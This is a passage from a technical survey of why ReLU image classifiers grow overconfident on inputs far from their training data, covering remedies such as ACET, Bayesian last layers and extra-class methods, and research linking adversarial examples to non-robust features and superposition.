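Any such ray ends up in one region and stays there. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points of the ray, it contains the whole stretch between them. The ray therefore cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it can change regions only finitely many times.

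The theorem assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ with

$$\lim_{α \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(αx)}}{\sum_l e^{f_l(αx)}} = 1$$

To prove this, write $v_l$ for the row of class $l$ in the last region. The logit of class $l$ is then $α\,v_l \cdot x + a_l$, a straight line in α with slope $v_l \cdot x$. Let $k$ be the class with the steepest slope. Its softmax probability is

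$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \neq k} e^{\,α (v_l - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}$$

Every $(v_l - v_k)\cdot x$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability approaches 1. The constants don't change this limit because they don't grow with α.

Two classes with different rows can have equal slopes only if $x$ lies on a particular flat slice of the input space. These slices have no volume, which is why the theorem holds for "almost every" input. Identical rows would be a more serious exception, because if the two leading classes had the same row, their logits would stay a fixed distance apart and neither probability could approach 1. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would have identical rows in all its outer regions, and they know of no way to make training produce them.

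Suppose two logits grow along a ray with slopes of 0.5 and 0.3, and both constants are zero. At a scale of 1, the gap between the logits is 0.2 and the confidence is 55%. At a scale of 10, the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. At a scale of 50, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%.

Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only delays the rise in confidence. With a temperature of 1,000, confidence is barely above 50% at a scale of 50 but reaches 99.995% at a scale of 50,000.

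The proof applies to untrained networks as well as trained ones, and it assumes nothing about how the network behaves near its training images. Adversarial training leaves the network piecewise affine, so it does not remove the effect. In ReLU networks, false confidence far from the training data therefore has a cause that does not depend on adversarial examples.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied what happens when only one input value grows, such as a single measurement in a patient's record. They proved that, under mild conditions, common measures of uncertainty settle at a fixed level instead of continuing to rise. The result extends to ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. If three of five networks become certain of one class and two of another, the average probability of the first class stays at 60% however far the input moves, and if all five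 agree, it approaches 100%.

### Radial basis function networks

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. In Goodfellow et al.'s experiments, an RBF network made no confident errors on Gaussian noise, and Hein and colleagues proved why. Each logit is a weighted sum over the $N$ training images $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} α_{kl}\, e^{-γ\|x-x_l\|_2^2}$$

Here the $α_{kl}$ are learned weights, and γ controls how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. Far from all training images, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each class almost the same probability.

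The theorem also gives a sufficient distance. Let $K$ be the number of classes, and let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training image satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{γ}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+Kε)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $A$ = 100, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.6 is enough to keep every probability between 9% and 11%. Deep networks of this kind had been hard to train, and Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

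### Images cannot go arbitrarily far

The theorem concerns inputs whose values can grow without limit, but colour values in an image have a maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying a bright image by 50 produces values far above 1, so the result is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

To test how far from the training data an input had to be in practice, they scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median scaling factor for a CIFAR-10 network was 8.1. It was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

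They then clipped the scaled images to make them valid again, setting every value above 1 to 1. The CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. For the other three networks, the share was between 98.7% and 99.9%.

Clipping moves an image off its ray, so the theorem does not explain this second result. At a scale of 8.1, clipping sets every value that started above 0.12 to the maximum. In uniform noise, that is about 88% of the values, so the clipped images are nearly white with scattered specks. The experiment shows that these networks can classify such images with almost complete confidence, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to photographs of unfamiliar objects.

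### Training for low confidence around noise

Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method for images, called adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). Half of each training batch consists of ordinary labelled images and the other half of noise. To make the noise, they shuffled the pixels of training images or drew values at random, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. The method minimises

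$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ\,\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \le ε}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss on labelled images. In the second, $Z$ is a noise image, $u$ is a perturbed version of it and $p_k(u)$ is the probability of class $k$. A 40-step PGD attack searches for the perturbation that raises confidence most, and training then lowers confidence on the perturbed image. This is adversarial training applied to noise, with equal probability for every class as the target. The limit ε is 0.3, or about 76 on the 255-point pixel scale, so the perturbations are large.

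A simpler version, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), uses the same noise without the attack. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 networks.

| Test images | Mean confidence: ordinary | Mean confidence: CEDA | Mean confidence: ACET | FPR95: ordinary | FPR95: ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% | – | – |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 78.3% | 11.8% |
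| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.8% | 67.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Perturbed CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% | 100.0% | 59.0% |

With ten classes, 10.0% is the lowest possible confidence. CEDA reached that minimum on noise but failed almost completely once an attack perturbed the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same weakness in 2014, when one gradient step was enough to fool a network trained on noise. ACET kept confidence low even against 200 attack steps, five times as many as in training. Test error on ordinary images barely changed.

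ACET also lowered confidence on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, although it had never trained on any. This is some evidence that the two faults are related. But the AUROC on these images was only 51.2%, about chance, so confidence still could not separate them from ordinary photographs.

An ACET network is a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies. For CIFAR-10, ACET increased the median scale needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, and only 3.4% of the clipped images kept confidence above 95%. For the house-number network, that share was still 50.2%.

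### Noise as a stand-in for unfamiliar images

Training on noise barely helped with CIFAR-100 images, classrooms or other ImageNet objects. These photographs have edges, textures and shapes like those in CIFAR-10, whereas a network can learn to recognise blurred noise without learning anything about unknown objects. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, and their network also put recognisable pictures made with the same encoding into it.

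The large improvement on house numbers also seems to depend on the details of training. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, trained one CIFAR-10 network with ACET around unblurred random noise and another around photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. On house numbers, the AUROC was 82.8% with noise and 93.7% with photographs, both lower than an ordinary network's 95.8%. On CIFAR-100 images, it was 85.3% with noise, 86.9% with photographs and 87.3% for the ordinary network.

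Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly across classes on the same photographs without any attack, did better than all three, at 98.8% on house numbers and 95.3% on CIFAR-100. Other photographs were therefore a better substitute than noise for the unknown objects a camera might capture, and searching for worst cases did not help in these tests.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

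A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, instead of the single value per weight that training normally produces, and averages predictions over that distribution. Far from the training data, small differences in the weights produce large differences in the logits, so the average should be less confident than a single network's prediction.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that it is enough to do this for the last layer. They start from a trained network and put a Gaussian distribution around its last-layer weights, with a wider spread where the training data say less about the right value. For two classes, the logit gap then has a mean $m$ and a variance $s^2$, and the averaged confidence is approximately

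$$σ\left(\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\frac{π}{8}s^2}}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + $e^{-z}$), which is the softmax for two classes. Along a ray, the mean and the standard deviation both eventually grow in proportion to the scale, so their ratio settles at a constant.

In the earlier example, the gap was 0.2 times the scale. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.4 times the scale. The averaged confidence is then 55% at a scale of 1, 68% at 10 and 69% at 50, and it never rises above 69%.

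The general guarantee is that confidence in the limit is at most

$$σ\left(\frac{\|μ\|}{\sqrt{\frac{π}{8}\,λ_{\min}}}\right)$$

where μ is the list of average last-layer weights and $λ_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction. This is below 100%, but it can be extremely close. If μ has a length of 5 and the smallest variance is 0.01, the bound is σ(80), which is 100% for any practical purpose. The theorem also covers only two classes. Its advantage is that the decision boundary stays where it was, so accuracy does not suffer.

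Experiments with ten classes gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer lowered a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, while a fitted temperature left it at 98.4%. On MNIST, confidence with the Bayesian version was still 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian was too narrow.

They also attacked noise images while keeping every value within the normal colour range. The CIFAR-10 network with the Bayesian last layer had a mean confidence of 99.7% on these images, so the guarantee about distant inputs did not protect against a search among valid images.

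*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, strengthened the guarantee. In an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network, the variance grows with the square of the scale, so its square root grows only as fast as the mean. The follow-up adds the effect of infinitely many extra ReLU units, whose combined variance is negligible near the data but grows with the cube of the scale. The ratio inside σ therefore falls to zero as the scale increases. With $C$ classes, confidence approaches $1/C$, an even split.

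If the added variance in the example is 0.01 times the cube of the scale, confidence falls to 52.5% at a scale of 1,000. The benefit was smaller on realistic unfamiliar images. The FPR95 for CIFAR-10, averaged over five test collections, was 38.9% for the ordinary network, 29.8% with the Bayesian last layer and 29.6% with the extension. The FPR95 fell to 24.2% when Kristiadi and colleagues also tuned the extension on noise images.

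### Density models and an extra class

Meinke and Hein reached the even split without a Bayesian network. They model how probable an image is under the familiar data and under a broad collection of other images, using a mixture of Gaussians for each. With equal weight on the two sources and $M$ classes, the final probability is

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(y|x,\text{in})\,p(x|\text{in}) + \frac{1}{M}\,p(x|\text{out})}{p(x|\text{in}) + p(x|\text{out})}$$

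Suppose there are ten classes and the classifier is 100% sure of "cat", but the image is 99 times as probable under the "out" model as under the model for familiar images. The final probability of "cat" is (1 + 0.1 × 99) / 100 = 10.9%. The Gaussians for other images are wider than those for familiar ones, so an image far enough from the training data is always more probable under the "out" model. The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which confidence is close to $1/M$. The same formula limits confidence throughout regions around noise images, which made the method an early certified detector.

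Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, returned to the idea of a class for everything else. An ordinary extra class does not escape Hein et al.'s theorem, because its logit is also a straight line far away and another class may have a steeper one. Their method, PreLoad, squares the activations $G(x)$ of the layer before the logits:

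$$z_{\text{extra}}(x) = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b$$

The weights $w$ must all be positive. If the activations grow in proportion to the scale, the ordinary logits do too, but the extra logit grows with the square of the scale and eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues proved that the probability of an ordinary class can never approach 100% far from the training data, and that in a ReLU network the extra class becomes the most probable along almost every ray, again provided that certain rows differ.

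The proof does not give the scale at which this happens. Suppose the example's two logits, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.3, are joined by an extra logit equal to 0.01 times the square of the scale, minus 5. At a scale of 50 the logits are 25, 15 and 20, so the first class still has a probability of 99.3%. The extra logit becomes the largest only at a scale of about 59.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations for each input, also prevents confidence from converging to 100% as inputs move far from the training data, because it keeps the later logits within fixed limits. Those limits can still allow near certainty, since a gap of 10 between two logits gives 99.995% confidence.

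The next table compares the FPR95 of several methods on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on realistic tests. The realistic results are averages over six collections, including two kinds of ordinary noise. The plain extra class, outlier exposure and PreLoad all used 300,000 additional training images. The density model fits Gaussians to an ordinary network's activations.

| Method | CIFAR-10: distant noise | CIFAR-10: realistic tests | CIFAR-100: distant noise | CIFAR-100: realistic tests |
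|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 51.1% | 100.0% | 77.2% |
| Density model | 0.0% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Plain extra class | 20.0% | 5.7% | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 25.9% |

The plain extra class averaged 20% on distant noise, with an error margin of 20 points, which is what one complete failure in five runs would produce. PreLoad removed that risk, but it was only about as good as the plain extra class on the realistic tests. Outlier exposure accepted all the distant noise, yet did much better than the density model on the realistic CIFAR-10 tests. A detector's behaviour at extreme distances is therefore a poor guide to how well it recognises unfamiliar photographs.

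## 2019 to 2025: perturbations as features, and what classifiers do not learn to notice

The theorems about distant inputs follow from the structure of a ReLU network, regardless of what it has learned. From 2019, researchers investigated whether adversarial examples arise from what classifiers learn from their training images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that many perturbations work by altering faint patterns that genuinely predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that helps, including patterns that people cannot see.

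### Non-robust features

For a task with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right] \ge ρ \quad \text{for some } ρ > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

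$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge γ \quad \text{for some } γ > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose the classes are cats and dogs. The shape of the ears has an average agreement of 0.6, and no small perturbation can lower this by more than 0.1, so the feature is robust. A faint texture in the fur has an average agreement of 0.5, but a small perturbation can lower it by 0.9, to −0.4, so that the texture points to the wrong class.

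This account is compatible with the linear explanation of 2014. It adds that the weights respond to faint patterns because those patterns help to classify ordinary photographs.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust features. For each training image, they picked another image at random, altered it until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the training image, and gave it the training image's label. A new network trained on these altered images in the ordinary way was accurate on unaltered test images and somewhat resistant to attacks. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The training images therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the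 same.

### Learning from perturbations alone

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to leave only the non-robust features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a wrong target class for each training image, such as "ship" for a photograph of a dog.
3. Perturb the photograph slightly until the classifier labels it "ship".
4. Store the perturbed photograph with the label "ship", although people still see a dog.
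5. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the target labels in two ways. With random targets, one dog might be labelled a ship and the next a frog, so the visible dog doesn't help predict the label. With fixed targets, every dog is labelled a ship, so the visible content is misleading. A network that learned from that content would call every dog in the test set a ship.

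| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The new networks were trained only on images whose labels looked wrong to a person, so their ability to classify ordinary images of dogs and ships must have come largely from the perturbations.

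The same idea could explain transfer. Networks that learn from similar data should pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that alters these features in one network should also work on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

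### Features and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies, some of which narrowed the claim. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a small perturbation can also carry faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. If the target labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first, but each attack moves it slightly towards the value for the target label. This creates a weak correlation that a new network can learn.

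To measure this, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that were provably robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random-target images and 6.8%, which is below chance, with the fixed-target images. Part of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-target images may therefore come from robust features, so the 43.7% from the fixed-target images is better evidence for non-robust ones.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain almost no useful features. The attack lowers one network's loss for the wrong label while keeping ten other networks' loss for the correct label low, so the perturbation exploits something peculiar to the first network. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, giving each image the label of the next class in the list. In the table, "shifted labels" means that an answer is right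 if it is that next class.

| Perturbations, limit 8/255 | Success on a new network | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks fooled the original network on more than 98% of images. But a network trained on images from the second attack learned from the visible objects and their shifted labels, and learned almost nothing from the perturbations.

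Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features to learn. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 labels classified almost every test image differently after a change of 0.01. It had still been robust after a single pass through the data, before fitting the wrong labels bent the decision boundary close to the images.

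In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed that such bugs exist and denied having claimed otherwise. They had claimed that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as useful non-robust features remain. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, as their explanation of transfer predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between bugs and features, and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

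It is less clear whether non-robust features are properties of the images or of a way of learning from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared ordinary training on labels with methods that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features that were useful to networks trained in one way were not useful to networks trained in another, and adversarial examples hardly transferred between these networks. So non-robust features may predict labels without being features that every good model of the images would learn.

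### Clothes labelled as digits

In one of the replies, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and the first network's wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set, so those labels had passed on some of what the first network had learned.

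Wallace then ran a digit classifier on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The classifier labelled one dress an "8", for example. A new network trained only on these pictures and the classifier's labels recognised 91.0% of real handwritten digits.

All of the labels were wrong as descriptions of clothing, but they were not arbitrary, because another network could learn most of the skill of reading digits from them. The simplest explanation is that the classifier responds to the curves and strokes of a dress in much the way it responds to those of a digit. Its features for telling an 8 from a 3 produce an answer for any picture that contains suitable shapes. Wallace kept only the labels, so the experiment does not show how confident the classifier was.

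Engstrom and colleagues accepted the results as further examples of features passing from one network to another through labels. They disputed that any set of images labelled consistently with a network is enough to reproduce it, because Nakkiran's images were labelled consistently and did not reproduce the original classifier.

### When the perturbation outweighs the image

The experiments with relabelled images used a separate perturbation for each one. Universal perturbations allow a more direct test of whether a perturbation is a feature, because the same pattern can be shown to the network with or without a photograph. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, ran an ImageNet network three times: on a photograph $a$, on a perturbation $b$, and on their sum $c$. They compared the three lists of logits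 using the Pearson correlation coefficient:

$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\text{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{σ(L_a)\,σ(L_c)}$$

Here $L_a$ is the list of logits for $a$, cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The coefficient is 1 if the logits in one list rise and fall in exact proportion to those in the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The table shows invented logits for four classes.

| Input | Dog | Cat | Sea lion | Truck | Correlation with the sum |
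|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Perturbation alone | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Photograph plus perturbation | 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 | – |

To people, the sum looks like the photograph of a dog. Its logits, however, follow those of the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlations identified which one 96% of the time. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to a photograph, the photograph still largely determined the network's output, and the logits before and after adding the noise had a correlation of 0.91.

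When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those of the photograph alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the perturbation contains the dominant features and that the photograph acts like noise added to it. An untargeted universal perturbation also correlated with the sum more than the photograph did, but by a smaller margin. When a perturbation was made for a single photograph, the photograph correlated more with the sum and the perturbation correlated little, so this kind of perturbation seems to form a feature only in combination with its photograph.

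If photographs are only background noise to a universal perturbation, an attacker should not need pictures of the classes the network was trained to recognise. Zhang and colleagues therefore used unrelated photographs. They added the same pattern to all of them and adjusted it by gradient steps to make the network predict a target class, such as "sea lion". Because the photographs varied, the pattern had to work on almost any image. They report that this method performed about as well as methods that use the original training images.

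### Recognisable patterns that teach little

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal and single-image perturbations on a ten-class version of ImageNet. They designed every perturbation to make the classifier predict a chosen class. When magnified, the universal ones contained shapes people could recognise, such as birds, the heads of cats and dogs, and the outlines of cars. The single-image perturbations looked like noise.

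Park and colleagues cut 64 random 80-by-80-pixel patches from each universal perturbation and tested them separately to find out which parts mattered. The patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target. Universal perturbations still had some effect after a shift in any direction, but single-image perturbations did no better than chance (10%) when shifted by more than eight pixels.

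Park and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with both single-image and universal perturbations, and found that the universal ones made worse training data despite their recognisable patterns. The new network reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs when it learned from single-image perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones. Universal perturbations also transferred less often to other networks.

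The two studies seem to disagree about how much a universal perturbation contains because they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the pattern controls the network they computed it for, while Park and colleagues measured how much a new network can learn from it about real photographs. A single bird-shaped patch may be enough to make a network classify every image as a bird. But a new network trained on thousands of images with that patch can learn to detect the patch, which few photographs of real birds contain. Single-image perturbations differ between photographs, so together they reveal many more of the patterns that the first network associates with birds.

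Park et al. also varied the number of images that had to share one perturbation, and the results support this explanation. Accuracy was 74.5% when each image had its own perturbation, between 57% and 61% when two to eight images shared one, 34.3% with 16 images and 19.1% with 256. Making a perturbation work on more images seems to leave fewer, stronger features in it.

These results connect universal perturbations more closely with unfamiliar inputs than the 2016 experiments did. A universal perturbation shown by itself depicts nothing the network was trained to recognize, yet the network's logits for it resemble those for a photograph it labels "sea lion". The fooling images of 2014 were similar, in that many of them needed only a few features of a class to be assigned to it.

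However, the comparison does not extend to confidence. Dividing all the logits by ten would greatly reduce the classifier's confidence but leave the correlation unchanged, because correlation does not depend on their scale.

### Features in overlapping directions

Another line of work traces adversarial examples to superposition, the overlapping storage that lets a layer hold more features than it has units. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, and the directions have length one, reading off feature $j$ gives

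$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Interference from overlapping features adds up. Suppose the feature "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An ordinary photograph of a truck might activate three of these at full strength, which adds at most 0.3 to "cat". An attacker can instead activate all 100 at a strength of 0.1, which adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real cat would. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of stored features.

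Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on an artificial task. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence, so it can be recalculated exactly after any perturbation. The network must pass the evidence through a narrow layer. With six classes and two units in that layer, the directions of PGD attacks matched those predicted from the overlaps with a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many units as classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct one.

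They also varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations across all classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer into vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", largely as expected from the overlaps. Across attacks, the correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. The best match came from a network with an unusually narrow layer, which was only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the network with ten units. The correlation measures how well the theory predicts the pattern of an attack, not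 how easy the attack is.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Increasing the overlap between features generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Nobody can yet measure or control overlap directly in a real image classifier, so for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features chosen from a large set. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that their features overlap less.

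In the network's final stage, PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary photographs did, but FGSM attacks activated only 2% more. Stevinson and colleagues also expect such attacks to produce combinations of features that natural images do not. A perturbed image of a familiar object could therefore produce an unfamiliar combination of features inside the network. Neither team tested photographs of unknown objects, and both accept that adversarial examples may have other causes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not show that it is necessary.

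### What a classifier has no reason to learn

The research on features explains what a classifier responds to. In 2025, Li and colleagues, who tested the extra class for cups and skyscrapers, addressed why it doesn't learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that a classifier learns the features that separate its known classes from one another. Learning a feature that marks an input as outside those classes would not help it in training, because every training image belongs to one of them.

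A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, classified 95% of test images correctly. When it was given images of dogs, its activations overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Fur or four legs would be enough to separate a cat from a truck or an airplane, and dogs have both. Training therefore did not require the network to learn more specific features, such as the shape of a cat's face.

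A smaller network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled many dogs as trucks, with confidence indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. These failures require no perturbation and no search for a difficult image, though Li and colleagues chose networks with very few classes to make the problem visible.

Low confidence can also mean that a familiar image is ambiguous, as with the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several listed classes. When Li and colleagues used confidence-based scores to distinguish such photographs from images of unlisted classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. ImageNet networks were also highly confident about many unfamiliar pictures of striped textures, and the scores did no better than chance on them.

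The best-known natural examples come from ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They took photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes and kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence. A different network, DenseNet-121, was close to chance at separating these photographs from familiar images. Unaltered photographs can therefore mislead more than one network, as transferable perturbations do. Because the photographs were selected for fooling a classifier, ImageNet-O does not show how common such images are.

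Li et al.'s tests give a better idea of that. They used textures, iNaturalist photographs and ImageNet-OOD, a separate collection whose makers chose images because their classes were unlisted, without considering a network's confidence in them. Across 14 networks and the three collections, confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

### Giving the detector the answers

A detector can fail because the network's activations contain no sign that an image is unfamiliar, or because the detector does not use the part of the activations that contains the sign. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on a network's activations for both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. A real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images to train on. They treat whatever the oracle cannot separate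 as lost from the activations, although a more complex classifier might still recover some of it.

On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle could not fully separate the two groups for any of four ImageNet networks. But it did much better than the Mahalanobis detector, so the activations contained information that the detector did not use. Li and colleagues then limited the detector to the directions in which the activations varied most, keeping between 32 and 256 of them and choosing the number that worked best on the unfamiliar images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

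Nobody could make that choice in advance, because which directions help depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. The directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures and iNaturalist photographs.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap on documents, text and images. Over 19 tests, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs had AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. The gap was often modest, though. When Balachandran removed one class of document from training and used it as the unfamiliar class, the Mahalanobis detector had AUROCs of 86% to 94% for four classes. Li and colleagues' argument explains why detectors fall short, but it does not imply that they always do badly.

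### Remedies that leave the question unchanged

Modelling the familiar images directly, instead of relying on a classifier, does not avoid the problem. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar distribution flags numbers far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A rule that flags only large positive numbers reaches 92%, because a number such as −3 is improbable under the familiar distribution but even less probable under the unfamiliar one. Telling the two kinds of input apart depends on the ratio of these probabilities, and a model of familiar inputs supplies only one of them.

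Uncertainty about the weights does not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs either. Li and colleagues added a Bayesian last layer, which Kristiadi and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for distant inputs, to a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, uncertainty about the weights fell and the network became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did about as badly as an ordinary network. The additional images reduced uncertainty about how to tell the three classes apart but provided no information about what else exists.

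Outlier exposure does train the network on examples from outside its classes. On a CIFAR-10 network, it improved the detection of most collections of unfamiliar objects, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used in training. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed, such as blurred or noisy ones. The network had learned to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of images, including some that it should have classified.

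### Scale and pretraining

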